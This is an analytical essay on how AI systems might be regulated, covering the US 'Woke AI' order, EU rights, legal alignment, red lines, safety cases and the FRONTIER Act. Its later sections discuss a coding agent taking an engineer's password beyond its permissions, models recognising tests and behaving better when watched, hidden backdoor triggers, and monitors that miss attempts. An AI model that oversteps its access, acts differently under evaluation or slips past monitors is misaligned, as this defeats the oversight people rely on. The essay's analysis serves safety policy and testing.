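In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order aims to keep federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

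Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats:

- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
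- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) quotes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A developer can therefore keep some judgments by making them visible to users, so the order is partly a disclosure rule.

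The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, describes it as a set of transparency requirements. Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies, according to ExecutiveGov's *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles*. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts and update their internal policies by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own purchasing in a letter that May. Crowell & Moring warn that vendors who don't comply could lose contracts.

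The principles set no pass rate, which leaves much to each agency's judgment. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because a model may pick up a political slant from its training data without anyone at the company intending it. An agency would then have to rely on the more general ban on manipulated answers.

The order still depends on a government's view of what counts as ideology, even though truth and neutrality sound less political than core socialist values. A later president could keep the same two principles and give different examples of bias. But the order is much narrower than China's measures, because a company can still sell a model that breaks the principles to anyone except a federal agency.

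### Fundamental rights in the EU

The AI Act's stated purposes include protecting the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that the Act does not require models to reproduce what most users prefer.

The Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law, but the Act also requires some companies to assess and reduce risks to Charter rights. For example, a provider of recruitment software has to consider whether its system discriminates, even if most employers are happy with the results.

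Rights can conflict. An answer about a politician's medical history may inform voters while invading the politician's privacy. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a law may limit a right only if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of the right. A court can weigh the facts of one case, but a provider whose chatbot gives millions of answers a day has to approximate that judgment in advance. Compliance with the EU's rule is therefore hard to measure, even though the rights it refers to have a well-developed legal meaning. China's standard does produce a number, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone's rights were respected.

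### One disputed question under each reference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Taiwan should become formally independent. The chatbot could set out the main arguments on both sides or argue for independence.

| Reference | Giving both sides | Arguing for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual preferences | Acceptable if the user wants it | Acceptable if the user wants it |
| Fundamental rights in the EU | Acceptable | Generally acceptable as political opinion |
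| Enacted law | Depends on which country's law applies | Depends on which country's law applies |
| China's standard | Probably a failure, as a threat to national unity | Almost certainly a failure |
| US principles, if an agency buys the model | Acceptable | Acceptable if the user asked for that argument, but probably a breach if the developer secretly built it in |

The row on preferences becomes more complicated if the rule combines many people's views. Mainland China has about 1.4 billion people and Taiwan about 23 million, so an average across both would mostly reflect opinion on the mainland. An average across Taiwan alone could support a different answer, so the choice of population largely determines the result.

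Declining to answer is not safe in China either, because an evaluator might treat the question as one about the country's history or political system. A provider there would probably be safest having the model state the government's position. The same default would put a sale to a US agency at risk, because the model would favour one side without the user asking it to. A company that serves both markets may need two versions of its chatbot.

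European rights law doesn't determine which answer to choose. It would be more relevant if the chatbot insulted people because of their ethnic origin or gave worse answers to users from one group.

### Legal alignment

Kolt and colleagues, who are legal scholars and computer scientists, propose making law part of an AI system's design. They call this legal alignment and distinguish it from regulation, which imposes duties on the people and companies that make or use AI. A legally aligned AI sales agent would avoid fraud because its developer designed it to follow fraud law, even though that law does not apply directly to software.

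They describe three pathways:

1. Legal rules as content. The system follows the rules that would bind a person doing the same work. A coding agent that builds a website would check the licence of an image before copying it.
2. Legal interpretation as a method. If an instruction such as "respect privacy" is vague, the system considers its purpose and looks at similar earlier cases, as a judge might.
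3. Legal structures as a model. An assistant that handles someone's money stays within its authority, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when its instructions are unclear. Human agents have similar duties.

The "lawlessness" entry in the EU code resembles the first pathway, as does the wording in the Californian and New York laws about conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Kolt and colleagues cite the two American laws as some support for their approach.

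They describe legal alignment as a lower bound, because following the law is necessary but not enough for safe and ethical AI. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user to keep him talking may break no law and still harm him, so developers need other goals too.

#### Which country's law

A customer in Brazil might use an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to send an offer to someone in Japan. The relevant law could be that of the place where the agent operates, or where the server, developer, deployer, user or affected person is located. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems location data, contract terms and an up-to-date database of national laws. These would help a system apply a rule for choosing between countries' laws, but someone has to write that rule first. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. A statute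 could settle part of this by requiring an agent to follow at least the consumer protection law of the place where the affected person lives.

#### Intent

Legal alignment has the same problem with intention as California's comparison with human crimes, and rules based on conduct again avoid part of it. Negligence, for example, depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and an inspector could apply a similar test to the record of an agent's actions.

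Laws are also written with human speed and imperfect enforcement in mind. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even with a dying passenger, would follow the law more strictly than most people want. Large numbers of trading agents might manipulate a market in ways that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote rules for people.

#### Unjust laws

The argument from legitimacy works best in democracies. In China, the 2023 measures are law, so a chatbot that followed local law would have to uphold core socialist values, and enacted law would not protect against values chosen by the state.

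Kolt and colleagues accept that a well-aligned system should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. One possible response they suggest is to fall back on international human rights where national law violates them.

This fallback puts rights above enacted law, but someone must decide when a rights violation is serious enough to override the law. If the system decides, it is choosing which laws to obey, and they warn that this could undermine the rule of law. If the developer decides, a private company gains the same power.

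The exceptions also weaken the claim that legal compliance is a lower bound. If a good system should sometimes break an unjust law, perfect obedience cannot be a minimum requirement. "Strong default" would be a more accurate description. A strong default is still useful, because fraud, theft and computer hacking are illegal in most countries and are among the harms AI agents are most likely to cause.

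### What official endorsement of "human values" proves

Kazeev and Phan reject the inference that engineers can build systems to follow "human-centred values" because governments support them. They describe the OECD principles and the AI Act as compromises that negotiators reached under existing power structures. Such a compromise shows that governments could accept the same words, and they may have done so by leaving the hard choices open.

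They rely on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some basic values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. An engineer who endorses both liberty and equality still does not know how much of one to give up for the other. They offer no experiment to test this philosophical argument, but it is persuasive against any rule that treats "human values" as a single target for training. It is weaker against a rule based on fundamental rights, because courts can resolve conflicts between rights by giving reasons in each case, without a common scale.

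Kazeev and Phan also argue against training AI on the combined preferences of a population. They cite UNICEF figures suggesting that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Some of their other evidence is weaker. About nine in ten people surveyed in four Arab countries reported that getting a job through connections is common, but this shows only that they notice the practice, and many may resent it.

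Kazeev and Phan's alternative is to train systems to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow cultural differences elsewhere. Evaluators could check a forecast against what happened instead of asking users whether they liked it. Critics may object that these limits reflect Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice comes from a tradition, but reply that each limit can be checked against something other than people's preferences. The reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and uniform application of rules. Inspectors would find that hard to test in a single answer.

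Even an accuracy requirement needs someone to judge disputed cases. The American truth-seeking principle, which closely resembles this part of their proposal, leaves that judgment to the agency buying the model.

### The danger of state control over speech

A government that can prescribe a chatbot's values can influence what millions of people read. Under China's standard, an accurate report of official corruption might count as "harming the national image". The American order gives officials less power, but a company that wants federal contracts still has a reason to avoid anything they might call ideological. It may then change its chatbot for all customers, because maintaining a separate version costs money.

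One reply is that a government choosing its own software is acting as a buyer and bans nothing, which is a reasonable defence as long as the order affects only what agencies use. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not make groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By similar reasoning, an order that controlled how vendors' models answered other customers would be easier to challenge. How far the First Amendment protects a model's output remains unsettled, although Kolt and colleagues note that the amendment may rule out some restrictions on AI systems.

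Defenders of public rules can also point out that companies already choose their models' values, often with little public scrutiny. This is a better argument for making companies publish their choices than for letting officials choose instead, because people can switch chatbots more easily than governments, and a company can't fine its critics.

A rule based on fundamental rights includes freedom of expression, which a court can use to strike down a requirement that suppresses lawful opinions. A list of official values lacks this safeguard. How well the safeguard works depends on how independent the courts are.

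Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a system to omit information from laws that require it to state falsehoods. The EU's "right to be forgotten", for example, can require a search engine to remove certain results about a person. They argue that a developer can comply honestly with such a law by interpreting it narrowly and telling users when it has affected an answer. If the law prohibits that notice, the developer can publish a general description of the legal limits on its system.

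If a law requires a model to state something false, the model cannot answer honestly, so it would have to decline the question where the law allows that. If the law does not allow it, the developer must either obey or leave the market. China limits refusals, which makes declining harder.

A drafter can reduce the danger by having the rule refer to different sources of values for different subjects. It can refer to enacted law for conduct such as fraud, to fundamental rights for decisions about who gets a job or a loan, and to users' own preferences for matters that affect nobody else. For disputed political questions, the rule could require developers to publish any position they build into a model, without prescribing one. Complaints should go to an independent body, because a ministry should not judge whether a chatbot has been fair about the ministry's policies.

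## Requiring evidence of safety before release

A legislature could start with a few behaviours that almost nobody defends, such as an AI system copying itself to other people's computers, and forbid a system's release until its developer has shown that it won't behave in these ways. People who disagree about what a chatbot should tell users about Taiwan can still agree that it shouldn't copy itself. Requiring this evidence before release is the most demanding rule to come out of the research on human-compatible AI, because a developer that lacks the evidence can't sell its product, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

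In his Senate testimony, Russell argued that the rules for aviation, nuclear power and medicines already require evidence of safety before release, and that AI providers should have to show that their systems meet safety criteria. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

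### Russell's red lines

A red line is a behaviour that an AI system must never show, even if a user asks for it. In *AI*, a talk to other researchers, Russell (2024) preferred red lines to a general duty to be safe because what counts as safe depends on context and culture, so nobody can define it precisely enough to prove. Some behaviours are obviously unsafe and easier to define, such as replicating without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The developer would have to prove in advance that its system won't cross these lines. It might also have to build in a detector that nobody can remove, with an off-switch as a backup.

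The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by Russell and eight others, says a good red line should prohibit well-defined, measurable behaviour that nearly everyone regards as seriously harmful, and should apply in every country and context. The article discusses nine candidates and notes that some don't meet these conditions. For example, whether chemistry information counts as help with a weapon depends on what the user already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Unauthorised copying and hacking are better candidates, since an investigator can often tell from a computer's logs whether a program ran on it without the owner's consent.

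Russell and his co-authors also want red lines that are difficult to comply with, so that developers have to improve their engineering rather than just add an output filter. This condition is hard to justify in a law, because a simple filter that reliably prevented the behaviour would achieve the rule's purpose.

As with Article 55, the duty should begin when a system can first act on computers outside the developer's control. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach.

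In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Russell's research centre at Berkeley was among the organisations behind it. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, more than 200 people signed, including 10 Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify the lines, which probably made it easier to sign but leaves the hardest decisions to governments. They have yet to reach an agreement, and the deadline is weeks away. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) suggests using reports of real incidents to choose and revise the lines.

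### How much risk is acceptable

No engineer can promise that a failure will never happen, so a rule has to specify how unlikely a failure must be. In the newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

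That multiple corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year. The same article reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. These are personal guesses with no stated period, so they can't confirm Russell's figure. But his conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure, because even a risk of one in a million a year would exceed his limit at least a hundredfold.

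An official can't measure the rate of human extinction, so a usable rule would have to limit an earlier event that could lead to it. Suppose experts judge that one in 1,000 escapes by an AI system would end in extinction. To keep the risk of extinction below one in 100 million a year, the rule could allow no more than one escape in 100,000 years. Compliance with this limit would be easier to investigate, but the limit depends on the experts' estimate, for which they would have no data.

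### What a proof would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, describes how a developer might prove that a system stays within a limit. The proof has three components:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
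3. A verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The coding agent that found an engineer's password in a file shows how this might work. The world model would describe the company's files and accounts and the effect of each command. The specification would forbid any change to the customer database without authorisation. A verified program would check each command before it ran and block any that it couldn't prove acceptable. The developer wouldn't have to understand the billions of numbers inside the AI model, because the guarantee would come from that program.

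The proof could be correct and still fail to protect the database. If the specification treats every command sent with a valid password as authorised, the checker will approve the agent's use of the stolen password. To prevent this, the specification would have to refer to who gave permission, and the world model would have to include who may permit what. A red line against helping with weapons would be much harder to formalise, because the world model would have to describe what each user knows and what they could do with an answer.

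Engineers have proved useful properties of ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. People had designed that code in parts they understood. This method doesn't transfer directly to large language models, because developers produce them by training and can't explain most of what happens inside them.

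Russell proposes that computer chips should eventually run only software that comes with a proof of safety. Programmers have known since the 1990s how to attach proofs to code in a form that a computer can check quickly. Such chips would help against people who ignore the law, since officials wouldn't have to find them first. But the proposal would require replacing or restricting existing chips, and the chips could check only properties that someone had managed to specify.

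### Why testing can't easily replace a proof

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one failure occurs, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p.

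| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million |

Three million trials is a manageable number for software. If each took an hour, 10,000 copies of a system could finish them in less than two weeks. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is harder to ensure.

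Testers often create many trials by varying a smaller number of scenarios. If they make 1,000 versions of each of 3,000 scenarios, and the system nearly always responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they have about 3,000 independent results. These support a limit of one in 1,000, not one in a million.

Some users also deliberately try to make the system fail. Suppose one user in 1,000 does this, and one such attempt in 100 succeeds. The system will then fail about once in 100,000 uses, ten times the limit, even if it passed three million tests based on ordinary requests. Once an attacker publishes a successful method, others can use it against every copy of the model, so the failure rate can rise sharply overnight.

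Russell's testimony includes an example from his own research group. Programs that play the board game Go were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style. Millions of ordinary games would have suggested that the programs almost never lost to people. He also cites research showing that whoever trains a neural network can insert a hidden trigger that makes it produce a chosen output. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could run any number of trials without finding it.

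A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. More trials of the same kind would then reduce the random error in the estimate of its real-world behaviour, but would not correct this bias.

### Safety cases as a middle course

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The World Economic Forum article suggests that regulators could require a safety case for certification. It calls formal proof the "gold standard" but allows for other approaches.

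In aviation, such an argument supports a limit that no company could test directly. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't fly billions of hours before selling an aircraft, so they measure how often each part fails and argue that the backups won't fail at the same time. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how this reasoning can fail. Software that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor.

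A developer could make a similar argument for the coding agent, which took a password in 0.3% of its trial tasks. If two monitors each miss 1% of these attempts, and their misses are independent, the agent will succeed in about three tasks in ten million. The developer could support each 1% figure by showing that the monitor catches all of 300 planted attempts, so it would need 600 tests of the monitors instead of three million tests of the agent.

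If both monitors use the same underlying model, they may miss the same attempts. In the worst case, the second adds nothing, and the agent succeeds in three tasks in 100,000, which is 30 times a limit of one in a million. The developer should test the monitors together. To show that both miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000, it would need to plant about 30,000 attempts and have at least one monitor catch each of them. That is a hundredth of the number of tasks needed to test the agent directly, although planted attempts may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

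Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The safety regulator has to accept the operator's case before the installation can operate. But a British military aircraft also had a safety case when it exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A company that writes its own case is tempted to do the same, since it has usually already decided to sell the product.

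The Model Report that the EU's Code of Practice requires is close to a safety case, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept it before release. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States on 9 September 2026. A legislature that took up this call could turn a safety case into a condition of release as follows:

1. The law names the prohibited behaviours and the highest acceptable rate for each.
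2. The developer submits its argument and evidence, including every assumption that safeguards fail independently.
3. The regulator has people with no stake in the release try to refute the argument.
4. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may not release the system or let it act on outside computers.
5. If the system crosses a red line in use, the developer loses permission until the regulator accepts a revised case.

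The fourth item matters most because it determines who bears the burden when a system's safety is uncertain. Without it, a company could submit a weak safety case and release the system while officials were still looking for the flaw.

### Who has to prove what in the American proposals

None of the main American proposals fully adopts this burden of proof. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Anthropic drafted its own bill in October. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making it a crime to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.

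| Proposal | Who has to show what | Who decides | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's red lines | The developer shows that its system won't cross them | A regulator | The system stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, subject to court review | The model stays in use, except under a temporary order |
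| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department shows a catastrophic risk | A federal judge | The developer can release the model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prosecutors show that someone developed it | A criminal court | No conviction |
| White House Accord | No one has to prove anything to the state | The company | The company can release the model |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier. It would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

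This test can let very dangerous models pass. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. At $10 million per life, somewhat below the values American agencies commonly use, that is $10 billion. The model passes if the verifier expects $20 billion a year in benefits, even though the chance of disaster is 10,000 times the limit Russell gives for a nuclear meltdown. The people who would die may also gain none of the benefits.

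A developer can release a model without a favourable verdict from the verifier. The verifier must report at least every six months, and the developer must explain how it will respond to any recommendations. The bill fines developers that refuse access to the verifier or mislead officials, but it doesn't list leaving the risk too high as a punishable violation. All developers of frontier models must publish the results of their own risk assessments by the time they release a model, but nobody has to approve those results.

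The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. To act quickly, the Secretary could issue a temporary order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding, but would need a full finding to keep the model off the market for longer.

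The bill defines "imminent" badly. It applies the word to any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. The Secretary could argue that a model qualifies if it poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. A drafter could avoid the dispute by stating how likely the disaster must be and how soon.

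The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI described the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026 as "de facto licensing" and called for a proper statute. A single procedure would make such decisions more predictable. But if the Secretary failed to act, no one else in the federal government could restrict a model because of that risk.

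#### Anthropic's draft bill

Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases. The October draft would require the government to go to court to use that authority. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which relays a report by Politico, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. If the evaluator found that a catastrophe might be about to happen, it would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

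The judge could stop a release before any harm occurred, but only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. CSIS found similarly high thresholds across American bills.

Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official who wants to punish them for political reasons. But the department must then prove a danger using evidence that the developer mostly controls. If nobody understands a new model well, the department may have no convincing case, and the developer can release it. Under Russell's rule, the developer could not release such a model.

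#### The ban and the accord

According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders proposes a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. Under a ban, regulators would not have to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the system was superintelligent, and a developer might not know before training a system that it would be. The ban would therefore need a measurable threshold, which would have the same drafting problems as a red line.

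A public statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Russell signed it and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology, but it doesn't specify how much scientific agreement is enough or who would measure it.

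The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise could still release a model.

### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, some state laws. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, external audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" could lead to disputes, because a state might argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations.

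The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published the sponsors' argument that developers need "a single, clear national standard". The federal bill's standard for incident reports would be better than that of California's SB 53, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, even if nobody was hurt. This would probably have covered many of the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general. The federal bill also adds independent checks that SB 53 lacks.

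However, states could not go further. In particular, the bill would bar them from requiring outside certification or approval before a model is released. Congress would thus stop states from adopting an important part of Russell's proposal while declining to adopt it nationally. California's proposed duty to be able to shut a model down might survive, since it isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, but the independent tests of that ability probably would not.

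The bill also sets no separate start date for preemption, so states would lose these powers as soon as it became law, leaving a gap before the federal duties applied. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier, but they would have a year to do so after the first verifier with capacity received its licence. Delaying preemption until each federal duty applied would close this gap.

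States would keep their general laws, so California could continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. States could also regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

Congress has debated preemption before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for that provision. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

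The FRONTIER Act has not become law, so the state laws still stand. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by early September beyond its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources thought only a different bill, from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before then. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, unnamed sources told Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

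### If no developer can meet the requirement

One objection to Russell's proposal is that no company can prove how a large language model will behave. Applied strictly, the rule would keep every such model off the market, including those that help doctors and programmers and have harmed few people. Companies also argue that foreign competitors would keep releasing models.

Russell replies that the companies created this problem by choosing a technology that nobody can make confident statements about. In his talk, he imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refused to certify the birds because they kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and told the breeders to come back when they could prove the birds were safe. If the breeders found this hard to prove, that would be no reason to let people fly on the birds.

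This is a good answer to the claim that the industry must already be able to meet a safety rule. If a product could kill a large number of people, the developer's ignorance is a reason for caution, and the developer is better placed than the public to reduce that ignorance. But the analogy makes the choice look easier than it is, because aeroplanes were an alternative to the birds. Russell told the same audience that researchers weren't ready to offer an assistance game in place of ChatGPT. Refusing to release today's models would therefore mean losing their benefits for an unknown number of years.

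The reply also doesn't address foreign competition. A country that acted alone could keep dangerous models off its own market, but its people would still face the risk from models built elsewhere. That risk is a stronger reason to seek the international agreement that the Global Call demands than to delay rules at home, since a country's own developers can also cause a disaster.

A legislature could reduce the burden on developers by tying the evidence it requires to what a system can do. If a model only answers questions on the developer's servers, the developer could meet the red line against breaking into other computers by showing that the model has no way to reach them. The developer would need a much stronger case before giving the model passwords, internet access and permission to run programs. Russell suggests an even more restricted design, in which the AI only chooses the next valid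 step in a mathematical proof and so can't state a false conclusion from the facts it receives. He thinks such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable. If he is right, a company that can't prove its general assistant is safe could still sell a restricted system.

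## Checking compliance: tests, standards and auditors

If a company sells a general assistant without a proof of its safety, a regulator needs other ways to check the company's safety claims. Suppose the company reports that its coding agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000. The regulator could test the agent, ask whether the company followed a technical standard, or rely on an auditor. None of these will establish whether the claim is true unless someone can measure what the agent tends to do.

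### Why propensities are harder to measure than capabilities

One clear demonstration is enough to prove that an agent has a capability. For example, an agent that breaks into a test server once can break into servers of that kind. A failed attempt proves less, because the agent may have held back or the testers may have given it poor instructions. The testers can try again with better instructions.

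A propensity is a rate, so it depends on which situations the testers count. The coding agent took an engineer's password in six of 2,000 trial tasks, or 0.3%. If only 60 of those tasks left a password within its reach, it took the password in 10% of the tasks where it could. Both figures are correct, and the company would probably prefer to publish the lower one, but a customer whose staff often leave passwords in files would see the agent take them in far more than 0.3% of tasks.

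A checkable claim has to name the behaviour, the kind of task, the version of the model and the number of opportunities it had to misbehave. The regulator can then write new tasks of the same kind, keep them from the developer and run them on the version that customers use. It can also compare the results with logs from real use. If violations are much more common in the logs, either the tests don't resemble real work or the model behaves differently during a test.

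### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show that a model raises the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

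Other work from 2025 suggests that some models recognize tests and behave better when they do. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After training, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of a test and more if they were not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

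Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of transcripts from its automated alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

The problem had grown by early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had tested an early version and seen so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

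### What a measured rate of 1% can hide

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers run 1,000 tests and see 10 violations, a rate of 1%. All 10 come from the 200 tests that the model doesn't recognise, so it misbehaves in 5% of those. In general, if the measured rate is m and the model recognises a share r of tests, the rate in unrecognised tests is m / (1 − r).

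| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured violation rate | Rate when it does not recognise a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 20% |

If the developer's next version scores 0.5%, it may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave as often as before but recognise 90% of tests instead of 80%. An auditor can't tell which from the measured rate alone.

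Testers also need to run more tests if the model can recognise some of them. Three thousand tests without a violation would normally support an upper limit of one violation in 1,000, but if the model recognises 80% of them, only 600 are informative, and testers would need about 15,000 to support the same limit.

The formula is hard to use mainly because nobody knows r. Testers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, but it may recognise other tests without saying so. The model may also mistake real work for a test. If it does so in 10% of real tasks, and breaks no rules in those, its violation rate in real use is 4.5% instead of 5%. The formula also assumes that the model behaves perfectly in tests it recognises, but a model might break more rules in a test that it treats as a game.

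A regulator could still require developers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, with separate violation rates for tests with and without those signs. Tests built from real customers' tasks would be harder to recognise, though the developer would need permission to use them. Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem, but any harm it detects has already begun.

### When a measure replaces the goal

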